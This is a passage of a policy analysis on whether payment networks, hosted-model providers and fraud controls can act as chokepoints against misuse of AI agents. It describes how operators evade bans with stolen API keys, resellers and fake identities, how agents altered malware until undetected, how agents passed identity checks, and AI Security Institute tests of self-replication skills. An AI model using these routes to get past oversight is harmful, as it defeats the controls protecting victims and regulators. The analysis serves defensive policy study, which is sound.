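The payment rating is least certain for extortion and romance fraud. Like the ransomware victims whom Savage named as an exception, a frightened company or a devoted partner may pay by whatever method the criminal suggests. A criminal can also receive Bitcoin without an account at any company, and starts to depend on companies only when turning a large sum into ordinary money.

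The identity column has a similar complication, because an extortionist can break into a network without proving who they are but may later have to pass an identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange's refusal would come after the theft, so it would work by making future thefts less attractive.

### What do agents make cheaper?

The ratings could change if agents make it easier to switch suppliers. None of the cases includes a comparison of switching with and without an agent, so the analysis below is based on reasoning about what each part of switching requires.

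| Part of the switching cost | Would an agent lower it? |
|---|---|
| Finding suppliers and filling in applications | Yes, because it is mostly labour |
| Rebuilding sites, software and settings | Yes, for the same reason |
| Waiting for the supplier's checks | No, but an agent can help the operator apply early |
| Money that the supplier withholds | No |
| Phone numbers, identity documents and people for video calls | Only slightly, because the operator still has to obtain them |

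Suppose the shoe shop's operator loses its server, and later its merchant account. Replacing either takes 20 hours of work, worth $25 an hour. A new server costs $30 and is available immediately. A new merchant account takes five days to open, and the shop loses $1,000 in profit each day without one. For simplicity, this example excludes withheld money and any sales lost during the work itself.

Without an agent, replacing the server costs $530 and replacing the merchant account costs $5,500. If an agent does the work for $10, the server's replacement cost falls by 92%, to $40, but the merchant account's falls by only 9%, to $5,010. Replacing the merchant account, the stronger chokepoint, therefore goes from costing about 10 times as much as replacing the server to about 125 times as much.

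Some operators already use agents for this sort of work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which agents researched and registered domains, set up servers for phishing emails, and checked whether security products had detected the group's malicious software. If one had, the agents automatically modified the software until it was no longer detected, which had previously taken the group days of skilled work.

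AI agents probably reduce the labour of replacing domains and payment pages most for criminals who previously couldn't afford a team. BogusBazaar, a large criminal group, could replace them quickly without agents because it had a team to build the automation. An agent could give a lone operator a similar ability.

If the shop opened spare merchant accounts in advance, it would avoid the five-day wait but still lose any money the bank withheld. A bank that withholds part of a new seller's takings therefore seems better protected against agents than one that relies on a long application form.

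### Can an agent open the accounts itself?

The best published measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the separate skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without human help. These included passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud company.

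The Institute reported results for 11 of the 20 tests in the set. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. These are averages over all 11 tests, not success rates for identity checks alone. The models did best at obtaining money and computing, which an operator would also need to do to replace a lost supplier. They were worse at copying themselves onto a new computer and keeping access to it.

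The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks. The Institute warned that success in them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting, where a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, if a job has four steps and each independently succeeds 60% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 13% of the time.

But a 13% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. Ten independent attempts would give about a 75% chance of at least one success. The criminal can also do the hardest step personally, a possibility the Institute's tests did not allow for. A supplier that links the failed attempts and blocks them together would reduce the criminal's chances more than one that judges each application separately.

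The Institute's figures only cover models up to summer 2025, and newer models are more capable. Anthropic's 2026 cases give some idea of what happens in practice. In one, a Russian-speaking criminal automated sign-ups at exchanges and online marketplaces, got through their identity checks, and saved the verified accounts for later. The automation relied on several commercial services as well as the model.

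The same criminal also tricked real people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. The checks still had some effect, since the criminal had to find a real person for each account, but they identified the victims rather than the criminal.

### The case that little has changed

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that existing commerce and software already limit what agents can do. An agent can act on the world only through other systems, whose owners set conditions. In one of their examples, an agent tries to buy its user a rare book priced at $24 million. The card company declines the payment because the price is above the user's credit limit, so the agent's bad judgement does no damage.

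Desai and Riedl apply the same reasoning to malicious operators. An agent that wants to make thousands of phone calls needs an account with a calling service. Social networks limit how quickly an account can use their systems, so anyone running a large disinformation campaign must put great effort into creating untraceable accounts or hijacking real ones. Desai and Riedl note that companies were defending themselves against spam, networks of hijacked computers and other automated attacks long before language models existed. They expect companies to keep those defences and perhaps add to them.

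The history supports their claim that these barriers exist. Their argument that the barriers will remain high is less convincing, because the "great lengths" they describe are partly labour. Suppose a social network allows 100 posts a day from each account. An operator with 250 accounts can publish 25,000, so the limit depends on how well the network controls new accounts. An agent weakens that control if it consists of a tedious form, but most of the protection remains if every account needs a phone number that costs money.

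Stolen credentials are a problem for both old and new defences. The activist with the stolen API keys passed the account check every time, because the keys were valid. Desai and Riedl recognise that malicious operators can hijack accounts or disguise who they are, but treat the extra effort this takes as a deterrent. That effort deters less if software can search for exposed keys, test them and replace the ones that stop working, which is roughly what the activist's tools did.

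Desai and Riedl also discuss agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. Such an agent can use any website a person can, even one with no interface for software. It still has to log in, so their account of the barriers largely still applies, but who controls the login matters more.

### The hosted model as a new dependency

People who misuse agents also rely on a supplier that older criminals didn't have, the company that hosts the model. Chocron and colleagues explain that even malicious operators use hosted models because they avoid the cost of running a large model themselves and get the best available performance on long tasks. The model company can see more of the planning than any single supplier of a spammer could in 2010. It also keeps records of what each account does, which can help investigators trace an agent to its operator.

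This makes the model company a promising place to detect misuse. But detecting misuse is different from being hard to replace, and the cases suggest that operators can usually replace their model access:

- **They steal it.** Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
- **They buy it from resellers.** A reseller can spread many customers across many accounts, so the model company may never deal with the real operator.
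- **They combine suppliers.** One research platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Its operator regained access to Claude within days, and was soon using new subscriptions under new identities.
- **They run a model themselves.** In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months.

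The effort people put into getting access does show that they value it. One criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, largely to try to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and failed. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their login details to sell. A market like this would make little sense if good models were equally available to everyone, but it also gives banned operators another place to buy access.

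An early ban can still keep an operator off one company's model. On October 22, 2024, a North Korean group opened four accounts with Anthropic, using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to it. Automated checks banned two of the accounts before anyone typed a prompt, and the group abandoned the others. But the group's wider campaign, which used fake job interviews to infect software developers' computers, continued without Claude. Outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims.

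Some people who misuse AI need a hosted model only while they build their system. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with local models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account interrupted further development, but the system kept working.

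## Who can refuse an agent's payment?

When a model company closes an account, the agent's operator can still spend their money on another model, a server or a list of people to target. A payment company that recognised those purchases could refuse them.

Suppose the agent behind the invented shoe shop needs a server that costs $30 a month. It can pay with the operator's card or with a stablecoin. The server company receives $30 either way, but the payment method determines which companies can refuse the payment.

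### Paying by card

Since 2025 the card networks have been building schemes for purchases by agents. These schemes use a payment token, which stands in for the card number and works only within set limits. With Visa's scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, the purchase has four main steps:

1. **A company registers the agent.** Visa requires the business that provides the agent to pass an approval process and enter the agent in a registry. A business that signs up other agent providers must give Visa each one's legal name and website, plus either a business number, such as a VAT number, or details of its acquiring bank.
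2. **The cardholder authorises the agent.** The operator enrols a card and sets up a passkey, a login credential that works only on a particular device. The token that Visa issues works only for that agent, and only for purchases on the cardholder's behalf.
3. **The seller checks the agent.** The agent signs its request with a digital key. As Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains, the seller verifies the signature to confirm that the request comes from an approved agent and that nobody has altered it.
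4. **The card issuer decides.** The payment request goes through the seller's payment company and the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the operator the card. The issuer can decline it like any other purchase.

Mastercard (2025) announced a similar scheme, Agent Pay, which also accepts only registered and verified agents. It lets issuers and sellers see which purchases come from agents.

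Visa's registry is a chokepoint for companies that provide agents more than for the people who use them. Thousands of people may use the same shopping agent, and Visa could hardly remove it just because one of them runs a fake shop. Visa also may not deal with the provider directly, since another business can connect many providers through its own Visa identifier. To stop one user, Visa would probably need the provider to close that user's account or the card issuer to block the card.

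OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets people buy things inside a chatbot conversation. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a payment token that the agent issues from its own Stripe account. The token has a named seller, a maximum amount and an expiry date, and the agent can revoke it at any time. Stripe also gives the seller estimates of whether the card is stolen or a bot is using it, and recommends whether to block the payment. When Stripe supplies the agent with a Mastercard or Visa token, the card network verifies and authorises the purchase, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*.

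Google's AP2 relies on signed permissions, called mandates, and has no registry of its own. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy specific items. Another shows the card network, and whoever holds the card details, that the agent may pay for them. If the user is present, they sign the final purchase. Otherwise, they sign a set of limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The companies compare the purchase with the limits and must reject it if it doesn't match.

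A digital wallet or other holder of the card details releases the payment token only after this check, according to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*. PayPal explains that issuers and networks then apply their usual risk models, with the mandate as extra evidence.

These checks should help honest users. The agent that bought eggs without asking the journalist would have needed a signature for the order if it had been using AP2 with the user present. But the checks wouldn't stop the shoe shop's operator, who really wants the server. The mandate is genuine and the amount is within the limit, so every check passes, because the companies check permission and have no information about the purpose.

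The operator can also avoid these schemes by letting the agent type an ordinary card number into a website. The issuer could still decline such an ordinary purchase, but has little reason to. It would know who the cardholder was unless the card was stolen.

### Paying with a stablecoin

The most widely used payment protocol built for agents is x402, which Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and the Linux Foundation now oversees. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that engineers reserved in the 1990s, as Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* recounts.

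In our example, the agent asks for a month of hosting and the server company's software replies with the price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer $30 in USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle issues, and sends the request again. A facilitator, a payment processor for x402, checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain) and pays the network fee. The agent needs a wallet, software that holds the keys to its tokens. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* notes that the agent doesn't need an account with the seller.

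| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The agent's request and the paying wallet | Its own sale |
| Facilitator | Both wallets and the amount | Payments it would have submitted |
| Wallet provider | Its customer's transfers | Those transfers, but only if it holds the keys |
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer on the public ledger, without names | Any use of its tokens in a wallet it freezes |
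| Exchange | Its customer's identity, deposits and withdrawals | Buying or selling crypto through that exchange |

The seller is well placed to notice misuse, because it knows what it is selling and can read the request. A company that sells web scraping, for example, sees which pages the agent wants to copy. But if it blocks the agent's wallet, the operator can create another for free.

Facilitators seem to be a weak chokepoint, even though a few of them handle most payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that one facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase built. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that three facilitators handled 71% of payments across all blockchains in May 2026. However, the protocol is open, and public lists already name 30 facilitators on Base. Ling and colleagues also calculated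 that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments they studied for about $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. The market therefore looks more like the cheap, convenient registrars that spammers used than the few banks that would accept them.

Someone must also notice a payment before they can refuse it. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain monitoring company TRM Labs, explains that payment controls often assume a human decision, such as a confirmation step. In x402, the agent signs the payment and the facilitator submits it with no review in between. The payments are also too small to trigger most alerts based on value, and frequent enough to exceed most limits on the number of transactions. A monitor that flagged every wallet that pays frequently would constantly flag ordinary software.

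A blockchain transfer usually can't be reversed, or even disputed as a card payment can. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe an attacker who hijacked an agent called AIxbt and made it send about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. They also mention an agent that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

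### How much do agents buy?

Agents still make few purchases on either route. Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by mid-November 2025, but cardholders who have access may not use it. In October 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that agent commerce was still "very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business. Visa processed 281 billion transactions that year and did not disclose how many involved agents (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents handled 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, or 0.2% by value.

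x402 payments are public on the blockchain, but a simple count of them is misleading. Because facilitators pay the fees, anyone can send millions of payments between their own wallets at almost no cost. In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

Ling and colleagues tried to separate such traffic from real commerce in $44.1 million of payments made on Base over 280 days to June 2026. By number, 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that the money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed group. Another 64% were between wallets that shared a source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses, though some of these could involve real customers of a company that manages many wallets. Ling and colleagues could therefore only put the value of independent commerce between $187,861, the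 amount that clearly reached a named service, and $20.3 million.

Even real commerce may not involve AI, because an ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge counted $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of this looked like agent payments, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in about 16 months. The tests rely on varied prices, so they may miss agents that keep buying the same thing.

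Higher estimates usually leave out one of these steps. Visa and the data company Artemis counted $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing test traffic and wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate volume. *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, a newsletter from the crypto investor a16z by Catalini, Crowley and colleagues, gives about $1.6 million a month after similar filtering, compared with a widely reported $24 million. Neither filter would remove payments by a script that buys something real.

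Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives the largest total, but it counts every payment that uses the same technical method as x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the blockchain record doesn't show which of these payments came through x402. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of Bitquery's total.

These figures are a poor measure of crime, because an extortionist who asks for Bitcoin doesn't use x402, and neither does an operator who pays a hosting company with an ordinary crypto transfer.

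### Denton's proposal

Denton proposed controlling agents through payments in September 2025, on a blog where Bank of England staff give their own views. Denton argues that governments can regulate the training of large models through advanced chips because the chips are easy to detect and count, few companies supply them, and suppliers can refuse to sell. Payments share these properties, Denton argues, so they offer similar control once a model is in use.

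Access to money makes an agent more capable because it can hire people, buy computing or advertise. Denton wants humans to be able to revoke this access. The rules would restrict agents' spending without reducing people's existing financial freedom, and regulators could relax them if the fears proved exaggerated.

Denton lists five possible tools, and the table below compares how they might work on each route. The ratings are judgements based on how the routes work, since nobody has tested the tools on agents. In a self-held wallet, the operator has the keys and no company has to approve a transfer.

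| Denton's tool | Card payments | Self-held crypto wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of wallets that agents control | Partly in place, because card schemes register agent providers | Hard to enforce, because anyone can create a wallet |
| Tighter management of the software connections (APIs) that agents use | Visa already approves each stage of access to its scheme | Only works at sellers, facilitators and other companies |
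| Limits on purpose, number or value | Payment tokens can limit the seller and amount | Weak if the operator can open another wallet |
| Flagging and escalating unusual activity | Issuers already look for unusual purchases | The ledger is public, but agents look like scripts |
| Powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off | An issuer or network can decline payments | A stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens |

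Card payments largely have the four properties, provided the agent identifies itself. x402 payments are easy to quantify in dollars and heavily concentrated in USDC. Detection is the weak point, because a rule for agents is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which payments agents made.

Denton's two levels of access would also give dishonest operators a reason to pass off their agents' purchases as their own if agents faced tighter limits than people. Controls that link agents to people, often called know-your-agent schemes, might reduce this problem. The proposal seems better suited to Denton's main concern, an agent that pursues its own goals and has no bank account or legal identity.

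Denton also writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". The French-speaking activist's campaign, which ran on stolen model access, is a counterexample.

### Does crypto escape these controls?

Denton gives three replies to the objection that agents could use crypto instead. First, most important economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system. Second, people who use crypto usually have to exchange it for ordinary money at some point, so exchanges remain chokepoints. Third, even decentralised networks tend to develop a few large hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

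The last prediction already fits x402. Hodge found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value of x402 payments, which gives its issuer, Circle, unusual power. Circle can blocklist a wallet so that it cannot send or receive USDC, even if the operator holds the keys. Under the GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, issuers must be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze their tokens.

In November 2023 Tether, the issuer of the biggest stablecoin, announced that it had frozen about $225 million of its tokens in self-held wallets that it linked to a romance-fraud syndicate in Southeast Asia. But the investigation had taken months, and an issuer must identify the wallet before the money moves.

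An operator whose wallet is frozen loses the money in it and has to replace the wallet. The freeze could end the shoe shop's business if its operator has $200,000 in stolen money there. But if an agent's wallet holds $50 for the next server bill, the operator loses only that $50 and the few minutes it takes to set up another wallet. Freezing is therefore a better way to recover the proceeds of misuse than to stop an agent from buying supplies.

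Marino and Juels argue that giving agents crypto creates new kinds of harm. They accept that token freezes and exchanges can limit this harm, but doubt that these controls are enough. Some exchanges and issuers barely check their customers, and stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. An operator can also hold a currency such as Bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

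### Code without an operator

Marino and Juels are particularly concerned about smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and send money. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. If nobody can change the contract, it may keep attracting victims after someone shuts down the agent. The agent could also offer a reward for a crime through a contract that pays automatically, so the criminals wouldn't have to trust each other.

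The litigation over Tornado Cash tested what a government can do about code like this. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which pools people's crypto to make payments harder to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at the sanctioned addresses, and GitHub removed the project's code. But most deposits were in ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it, and the main contracts kept running because nobody could switch them off.

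Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that contracts nobody can change or control are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling binds only federal courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Congress could change the law, but that still wouldn't give anyone a way to stop the contracts.

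Prosecutors also pursued the people who built the mixer. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. A conviction may discourage other developers, but it cannot stop a contract that is already running.

The case suggests that Denton's reply is only partly right for agents. A government can still put pressure on the companies around a contract, including the token issuer, the website host and the exchanges. If the contract holds a currency without an issuer and its users don't need a website, the government has few of those companies left to pressure.

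Marino and Juels suggest building controls into the agent's own tools, such as spending limits, wallets that need a second signature, and smart contracts with an off switch. These would have helped the owner of the agent that sent the $450,000 tip, but a dishonest operator who builds the agent and holds its keys can leave them out. The suggested requirement that stablecoin companies get human approval for unusual transfers is harder to avoid, though the human who approves could be the criminal.

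### Can an operator manage on crypto alone?

Denton's point about exchanges depends on the operator eventually wanting ordinary money. Most criminals probably will, to cover expenses such as rent, but they may not need it to pay the agent's running costs.

In the data-theft case that Anthropic described, the lowest ransom demand was $75,000 in Bitcoin. If an agent's suppliers accepted crypto and charged $200 a month for model access and $30 a month for a server, one such payment would cover its costs for about 27 years. In that case, an exchange could not stop the agent by refusing to convert the Bitcoin.

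According to a16z crypto, x402 sellers already offer web scraping at one cent a query, browser sessions, image generation, and contact details from business and phone directories. All of these have ordinary uses but could also help someone find and deceive victims. Several of the sellers also take cards, so x402 has mainly removed the need for an account.

There are fewer sellers than the catalogues suggest. Ling and colleagues found that 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 separate recipients, 249 of which had ever earned $10. Only about half of the advertised sites still responded with a request for payment. Bitquery found about 1,300 sellers on Base that took ten or more payments in July 2026, and roughly three quarters were still trading in August.

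Whether these supplies are enough depends on the misuse. A spy or extortionist mainly needs computing, software and model access, so crypto could probably cover the running costs. The dating-app studio would also have to pay its human workers, who may not want stablecoins. A worker with a false identity has to accept wages in whatever form the employer pays them. The shoe shop can buy supplies with crypto, but its customers still expect to pay by card.

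That last dependence could weaken if people start sending their own agents to shop. Catalini and colleagues note that a payment company may struggle to assess a seller with no website or legal entity. With x402, such a seller can start trading without an acquiring bank. A fake shop could do the same, and nobody would withhold part of its income or let its customers reverse their payments.

Buyers may want some of that protection back. Bitquery found one processor on Base that charges about 1% and uses a contract to hold customers' money until a sale is complete. The processor handled about $5.8 million for fewer than 75 merchants in August 2026. If honest buyers insisted on such a service, a fake shop would again need a company that could turn it away.

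## How well do money-laundering and fraud controls work?

Proposals to control agents through payments borrow from rules that banks have followed for decades. Denton would extend those rules to agents, and the plan for cloud companies to screen their customers cites the success of know-your-customer (KYC) checks in finance. There is little evidence of that success against money laundering, where even the amount of crime is a rough estimate. There is better evidence on fraud, because victims usually notice and report their losses.

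### From a customer check to a seizure

Suppose the operator of the invented shoe shop opens a British bank account to receive its takings. The money-laundering controls then work in five steps:

1. **Customer check.** The bank confirms the operator's identity and asks what the account is for. A good set of false documents may get through, and so may a money mule using real ones.
2. **Monitoring.** The bank's software looks for unusual activity, such as money that leaves as soon as it arrives, and staff review the alerts.
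3. **Report.** If staff suspect money laundering, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit. The unit sits within the National Crime Agency, as AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026) explains. The bank can also ask for consent before it handles money it suspects.
4. **Investigation.** Police or another agency decide whether to pursue the report.
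5. **Seizure.** A court can freeze the money and later order its forfeiture.

Most suspicious activity reports don't lead to a seizure. British firms filed 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report* attributes more than 725,000 of them to banks. Of the total, 57,666 were requests for consent. According to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance*, those requests helped the authorities deny criminals a record £382.6 million through 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints. That is about one such action for every 28 requests, or one for every 423 reports.

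These ratios are not false-alarm rates, because a report can be right and still lead nowhere if nobody has time to investigate it. A report can also help in a different case, and the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* calls the reports a vital source of intelligence on many kinds of crime. That benefit may be real but is hard to measure.

False alarms are likely to be common when criminals are rare. A bank with a million accounts might have 1,000 that belong to criminals. If its software flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest accounts, it will flag 900 criminal accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92% of the alerts will be wrong. Agents' small, frequent payments could add to the false alarms.

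Requiring more reports from banks doesn't necessarily stop more criminal money. In 2023 the UK government raised the value below which banks can handle suspicious money without asking for consent. The number of requests fell, but the National Crime Agency found no marked effect on the amount denied to criminals.

### What share of criminal money do the authorities stop?

The best-known estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), is that criminals may have laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's economic output (UN Information Service, *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009*, 2011). Authorities seized or froze less than 1% of illicit flows. The journalism network OCCRP reports UNODC's more precise figure as about 0.2%.

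The calculation divides the money seized by an estimate of the money criminals made. Governments can in principle count seizures, but nobody can count criminal income directly. UNODC's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) calls measuring these flows a daunting task.

Ronald Pol reached a similar result in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the calculation, which Pol describes as necessarily broad:

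**$3 billion intercepted ÷ $3 trillion in criminal income = 0.1%**

Pol also estimates that businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times what the authorities recover. The exact percentage of criminal proceeds intercepted is unreliable, but it is fairly safe to conclude that it is tiny. If criminals made only a third as much as Pol assumes, authorities would still have intercepted just 0.3%.

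Seizures are an incomplete measure of success, though, because a control that deters a crime leaves nothing to seize. Pol's earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, calls the share of money seized an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. An article on the news site interest.co.nz makes a related distinction between what police produce, such as arrests and seizures, and the crime they prevent. By that standard, the size of a seizure doesn't prove that a control succeeded or failed.

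On Pol's figures, the controls' $300 billion cost equals 10% of criminal income. If each dollar criminals fail to make counts as a dollar of benefit, the controls would have to prevent about a tenth of profitable crime to pay for themselves. Preventing less could be enough if the crimes prevented do more harm than the criminals' lost income reflects, as violent crimes do. In *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, the think tank ECAEF asks how far the rules deter criminals but offers no estimate.

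El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a book review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, writes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed money laundering. The scale of laundering still fits the old estimate of 2 to 5% of world output, but that range is so wide that laundering could fall by half, from 5% to 2.5%, and stay within it.

### Why getting the money out is the hard part

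Controls may do more good when they target a step that criminals find difficult. For example, stealing a bank login is often easier than using it to take money. If a thief sends the money to an account in their own name, the bank can identify them, and if the victim complains quickly, the bank may be able to reverse the transfer.

The thief therefore needs a money mule, who receives the transfer and then withdraws the cash or forwards the money in a form that nobody can reverse. When the bank investigates, it traces the transfer to the mule, who may have to repay the money. The Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made this argument in 2012 and concluded that the supply of mules limited this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords did.

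Suppose a gang has logins to 1,000 accounts holding £2,000 each, and controls ten mule accounts that can each pass on £5,000 before the bank closes them. The gang can therefore take only £50,000 of the £2 million. Ten more mule accounts would double that amount, but 1,000 more logins would not increase it.

An agent would not help this gang much by stealing more logins, but it would by recruiting mules or by opening accounts, which the Russian-speaking criminal with the stockpile of verified accounts was already doing. The gang's income then depends on how easily banks open accounts and how quickly they notice a mule.

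British data suggest that banks differ greatly in how well they control fraud. In 2024, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 34% of the money lost to one type of fraud but handled only 19% of consumer bank transfers by value (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Until Britain changed the rules in October 2024, these firms had little financial reason to improve, because a bank that received stolen money generally paid nothing towards the victim's refund.

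### What happened when British banks had to pay

The change concerned authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Passwords and security codes don't stop it, because the victim makes the payment. Banks do better against unauthorised fraud, where the criminal pays without the account holder's permission. In the first half of 2026 they stopped £810.5 million of it and let through £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). By the industry's own count, then, banks stopped about 70% of what criminals attempted.

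Britain first tried checking names through Confirmation of Payee, introduced in 2019. The payer's bank tells them whether the name they typed matches the name on the account. The Payment Systems Regulator has since extended the service to over 99% of firms that use Faster Payments, the main system for instant bank transfers, and credits it with helping to prevent fraud and misdirected payments.

The effect of name checks on losses is hard to establish. Consumers lost £460 million to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2023, four years after the checks began, but they might have lost more without them. A name check should catch a criminal who pretends that an account belongs to the victim's builder, but it would not catch a fraudulent shoe shop that asks customers to pay an account in its own name.

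The 2024 rules made refunds compulsory. The victim's bank must normally repay an eligible claim within five business days, up to £85,000, and may deduct up to £100. The bank that received the money then reimburses it for half. The rules protect individuals, charities and very small businesses that pay by domestic bank transfer. They exclude card payments, international transfers and payments to crypto exchanges.

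Victims get more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible scams between October 2024 and March 2026. They rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. The regulator saw no sign that people had become much less careful, which had been one fear about guaranteed refunds.

It is harder to tell whether the rules reduced fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared scams from the first year of compulsory refunds with scams from 2023, using data from firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It adjusted for the season because scams tend to peak in summer, and it counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so as to treat recent and older scams alike.

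On this basis the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Other measures moved in both directions:

| Measure | 2023 | After October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Losses to international APP scams | £21 million | £60 million (2025) |
| APP scam payments to crypto exchanges | About £59 million | About £153 million (2025) |

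The pattern across firms is the best evidence that the refund rules contributed. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut it. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve without any new policy, so this comparison probably overstates the effect. But firms also told Frontier Economics that the rules had led them to monitor incoming payments more closely and hold suspicious ones.

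Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses to international scams, which the rules don't cover, were stable from 2020 to 2023 and then nearly tripled. Payments to crypto exchanges also grew, but that growth began before the rules took effect, and many of these payments are included in the overall estimate of a 21% fall.

The cost-benefit calculation depends on how much of this displacement the rules caused. Firms spent an extra £44 to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million on the assumption that the rules caused the whole increase in international scams. The result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the net benefit is probably positive, because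 fraud would likely have grown without the rules.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, accepts in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that refunds have helped victims but says they are not stopping fraud. Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to UK Finance figures reported by Payment Expert (2026).

The two sets of figures differ mainly because Frontier Economics counts a scam in the month the victim paid, while UK Finance counts it in the month the bank closed the claim. An investment scam can take 18 months to come to light, so many claims closed in 2025 involved payments made before the refund rules took effect. UK Finance (2026) replies that counting by payment date misses recent investment and romance scams, whose victims often don't yet know they have been deceived. Both points are fair, so nobody can yet say how the rules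 have affected long-running scams.

In the latest figures, for the first half of 2026, APP losses rose another 22%, to £316 million, and the number of cases rose 25%. Delayed claims for investment fraud could account for much of the extra money, but probably not for most of the extra cases, because investment scams are a small share of the total. About 69% of cases were purchase scams, like the shoe shop's, with an average loss of roughly £700. Frontier Economics had already noticed small scams increasing again in the spring and summer of 2025. The refund rules probably reduced fraud in their first year, but the reduction may not have lasted.

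The UK is the only country that requires such refunds, according to the Reuters journalist Seers, so evidence from other countries can't help settle the matter.

### Who pays when the criminal tricks an agent?

The British rules assume that the person a criminal deceives is the one who pays. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova examines what happens when that assumption is no longer true.

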